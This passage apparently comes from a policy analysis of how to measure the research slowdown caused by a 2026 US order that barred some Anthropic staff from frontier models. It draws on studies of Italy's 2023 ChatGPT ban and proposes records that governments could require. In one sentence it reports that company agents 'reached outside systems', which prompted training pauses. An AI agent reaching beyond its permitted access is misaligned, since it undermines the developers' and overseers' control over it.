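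Staff who change jobs during the ban can also distort the comparison. Anthropic needed people to build the new classifier, and if most of them were Americans because foreign staff couldn't use Fable 5, the Americans had less time for research. Research output would then fall in both groups, and the comparison would understate the loss. An evaluator with a record of who moved could leave out the teams that lost people and check whether the result changes.

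Some of the order's effects reached everyone at Anthropic. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, citing The New York Times, reports that management's explanations changed several times and that many employees still didn't understand the reason for the order nearly a week later. If the confusion slowed Americans and foreigners equally, difference-in-differences would subtract it. The estimate would then correctly measure the effect of losing the model but understate the order's total effect.

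The confusion probably didn't affect both groups equally, because foreign staff had more reason to fear for their jobs. Rahman reported that in October, Anthropic warned investors that the government might take "targeted immigration or visa actions" against its employees. An order based on nationality can cause people to lose work time to such worries, but a waiting period that applied to all staff wouldn't. Researchers could separate the effect of worry from the effect of losing the newest models by comparing barred people who had used those models heavily with those who had hardly used them. Losing the models should mainly hurt the heavy users, while worry should affect both.

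### Evidence from Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded. Two research teams studied this sudden loss of access, using difference-in-differences to compare Italian programmers with programmers in nearby countries. Their data came from GitHub, a website where software projects publicly log each change to their code.

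*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) first studied over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users affiliated with an organisation, the chance of publishing a new software version on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, about half of its usual 2.4%. The estimate for the next three business days was too small to distinguish from chance. The ban had no clear effect on unaffiliated users or on broader measures of activity.

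Italians also searched more for virtual private networks and made more use of Tor, which conceals a user's internet address. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost time looking for ways around the ban, which would explain why output recovered quickly.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared four working days before the ban with four during it. This time they found no significant overall effect on output. Users had about a 23% chance of doing some productive work on a given day, and the estimate is compatible with anything from a 4% fall to a 9% rise in that chance.

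The ban reduced the chance of closing an issue, which usually means resolving a reported bug or request, by almost a third. Less experienced users became slightly more active during the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been giving these users wrong answers that they didn't recognise, or it may simply have been distracting them.

Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis as if Italy's ban had started a week earlier, and then as if it had started before Easter 2022. Neither false date produced the same pattern. They also dropped each comparison country in turn, which made little difference. These checks make it less likely that Easter or an unusual comparison country caused the results, but they can't rule out another event that happened only in Italy that week.

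Bonabi and colleagues objected that four days is too short to see an effect on software development, which goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity (measured by new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to merge them) by 6.4%. Users' adoption of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, reviews, discussions and issue reports increased by 9.6%.

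Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT raised productivity most for the least experienced programmers, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that this group did better without it. The studies' different time windows could explain the disagreement if beginners worked well without ChatGPT for a few days and then got stuck on problems they couldn't solve alone.

The 6.4% figure is the better guide to a limit that lasts for weeks, but a longer study also includes more unrelated events, such as the 25 April public holiday, which Italy and Portugal observe but France does not. Results can also depend on the choice of measure. The same two researchers, studying the same ban, first reported a 50% drop in software releases and later no overall effect. An evaluator who picks the measure after seeing the data can therefore find a large loss or none.

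None of these results gives a direct estimate for Anthropic. Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, much as Anthropic's foreign staff could still use Opus 4.8. But AI now does a much larger share of a programmer's work than in 2023, so the loss could be larger. The June bar on Mythos 5 lasted nine or ten working days, which avoids the worst problem of a four-day window but is still shorter than two of Larch's 5.5-day research cycles.

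### Pauses the companies chose

Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training in 2026 after their agents reached outside systems. Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, citing the company's October share prospectus.

These pauses are a poor substitute for the June order as evidence. A training pause stops work on a new model but lets staff keep using the existing ones, while the June order took models away from staff and let training continue. Larch also chooses when to pause. If it waits until a training run has finished, or moves its chips to other experiments, it loses less than it would under a surprise order. A pause after an incident can set development back by more than the lost training, because staff also have to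 investigate what went wrong.

The pauses are more useful for testing whether a measure works. Suppose Larch stops making its models more capable for 14 days. If its scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index normally rise by 16.6 points a year, it ends up about 0.6 points behind where it would have been. A score that could be off by 1 point can't reliably show even this complete halt, but logs of chip use and training dates should show it clearly.

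OpenAI paused some of its own work after the summer, so its pace in that period is a poor guide to what Anthropic would have done without the June order. A before-and-after study of Anthropic that includes the months when Anthropic paused would mix the effect of the pause with the effect of the order. Evaluators need the exact dates of each pause and a list of the work it stopped.

### Records to require before a limit

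The Commerce Department imposed the June order within hours, but nobody can collect data about normal output once a ban has begun. A government that wants to measure how its limits affect development speed would therefore have to require records from every frontier developer in advance, since it may not know which one the next order will apply to.

Cycle times, chip use, model scores and release dates describe the company as a whole. To separate the effect of a limit from other changes, an evaluator also needs:

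- **Model use:** which model each person used each day, and whether a rule based on nationality would cover that person. This shows who really lost access and what they used instead.
- **Work completed:** the tasks and experiments that each person or small team started, finished or handed to someone else. The records should cover at least 12 weeks before the limit and several weeks after it.
- **Changes of assignment:** who moved to safeguards, government testing or other work, and when.
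- **Other events:** the dates of launches, outages, holidays, security incidents and voluntary pauses.
- **An evaluation plan:** the main measure, the groups to compare and the expected loss, which the government should write down before it sees any results.

Chan and colleagues consider headcount and the distribution of computing power relatively easy to track, and researchers' use of time somewhat harder. A government could require the easier records first. Staff surveys would not adequately replace logs, because employees who want a model back have a reason to exaggerate what they lost.

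Records that link output to nationality are sensitive, particularly at a company that already fears action against its employees' visas. An independent auditor could replace names with codes, keep the key and give the government only the results for each group. With 400 barred staff, officials would learn the average loss but nothing about any one engineer.

A government can also create a comparison when it ends a limit. It may be unwilling to choose at random who loses access during a security scare, but it could choose at random who regains access first. Suppose Commerce is ready to readmit Larch's 400 barred staff but needs two weeks to process the approvals. It could readmit 200 randomly chosen staff in the first week and compare their output that week with the output of the 200 still waiting. With the same standard deviation of 4 tasks, this comparison could detect an output loss of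 about 11%, and nobody would wait longer than the two weeks the approvals already take.
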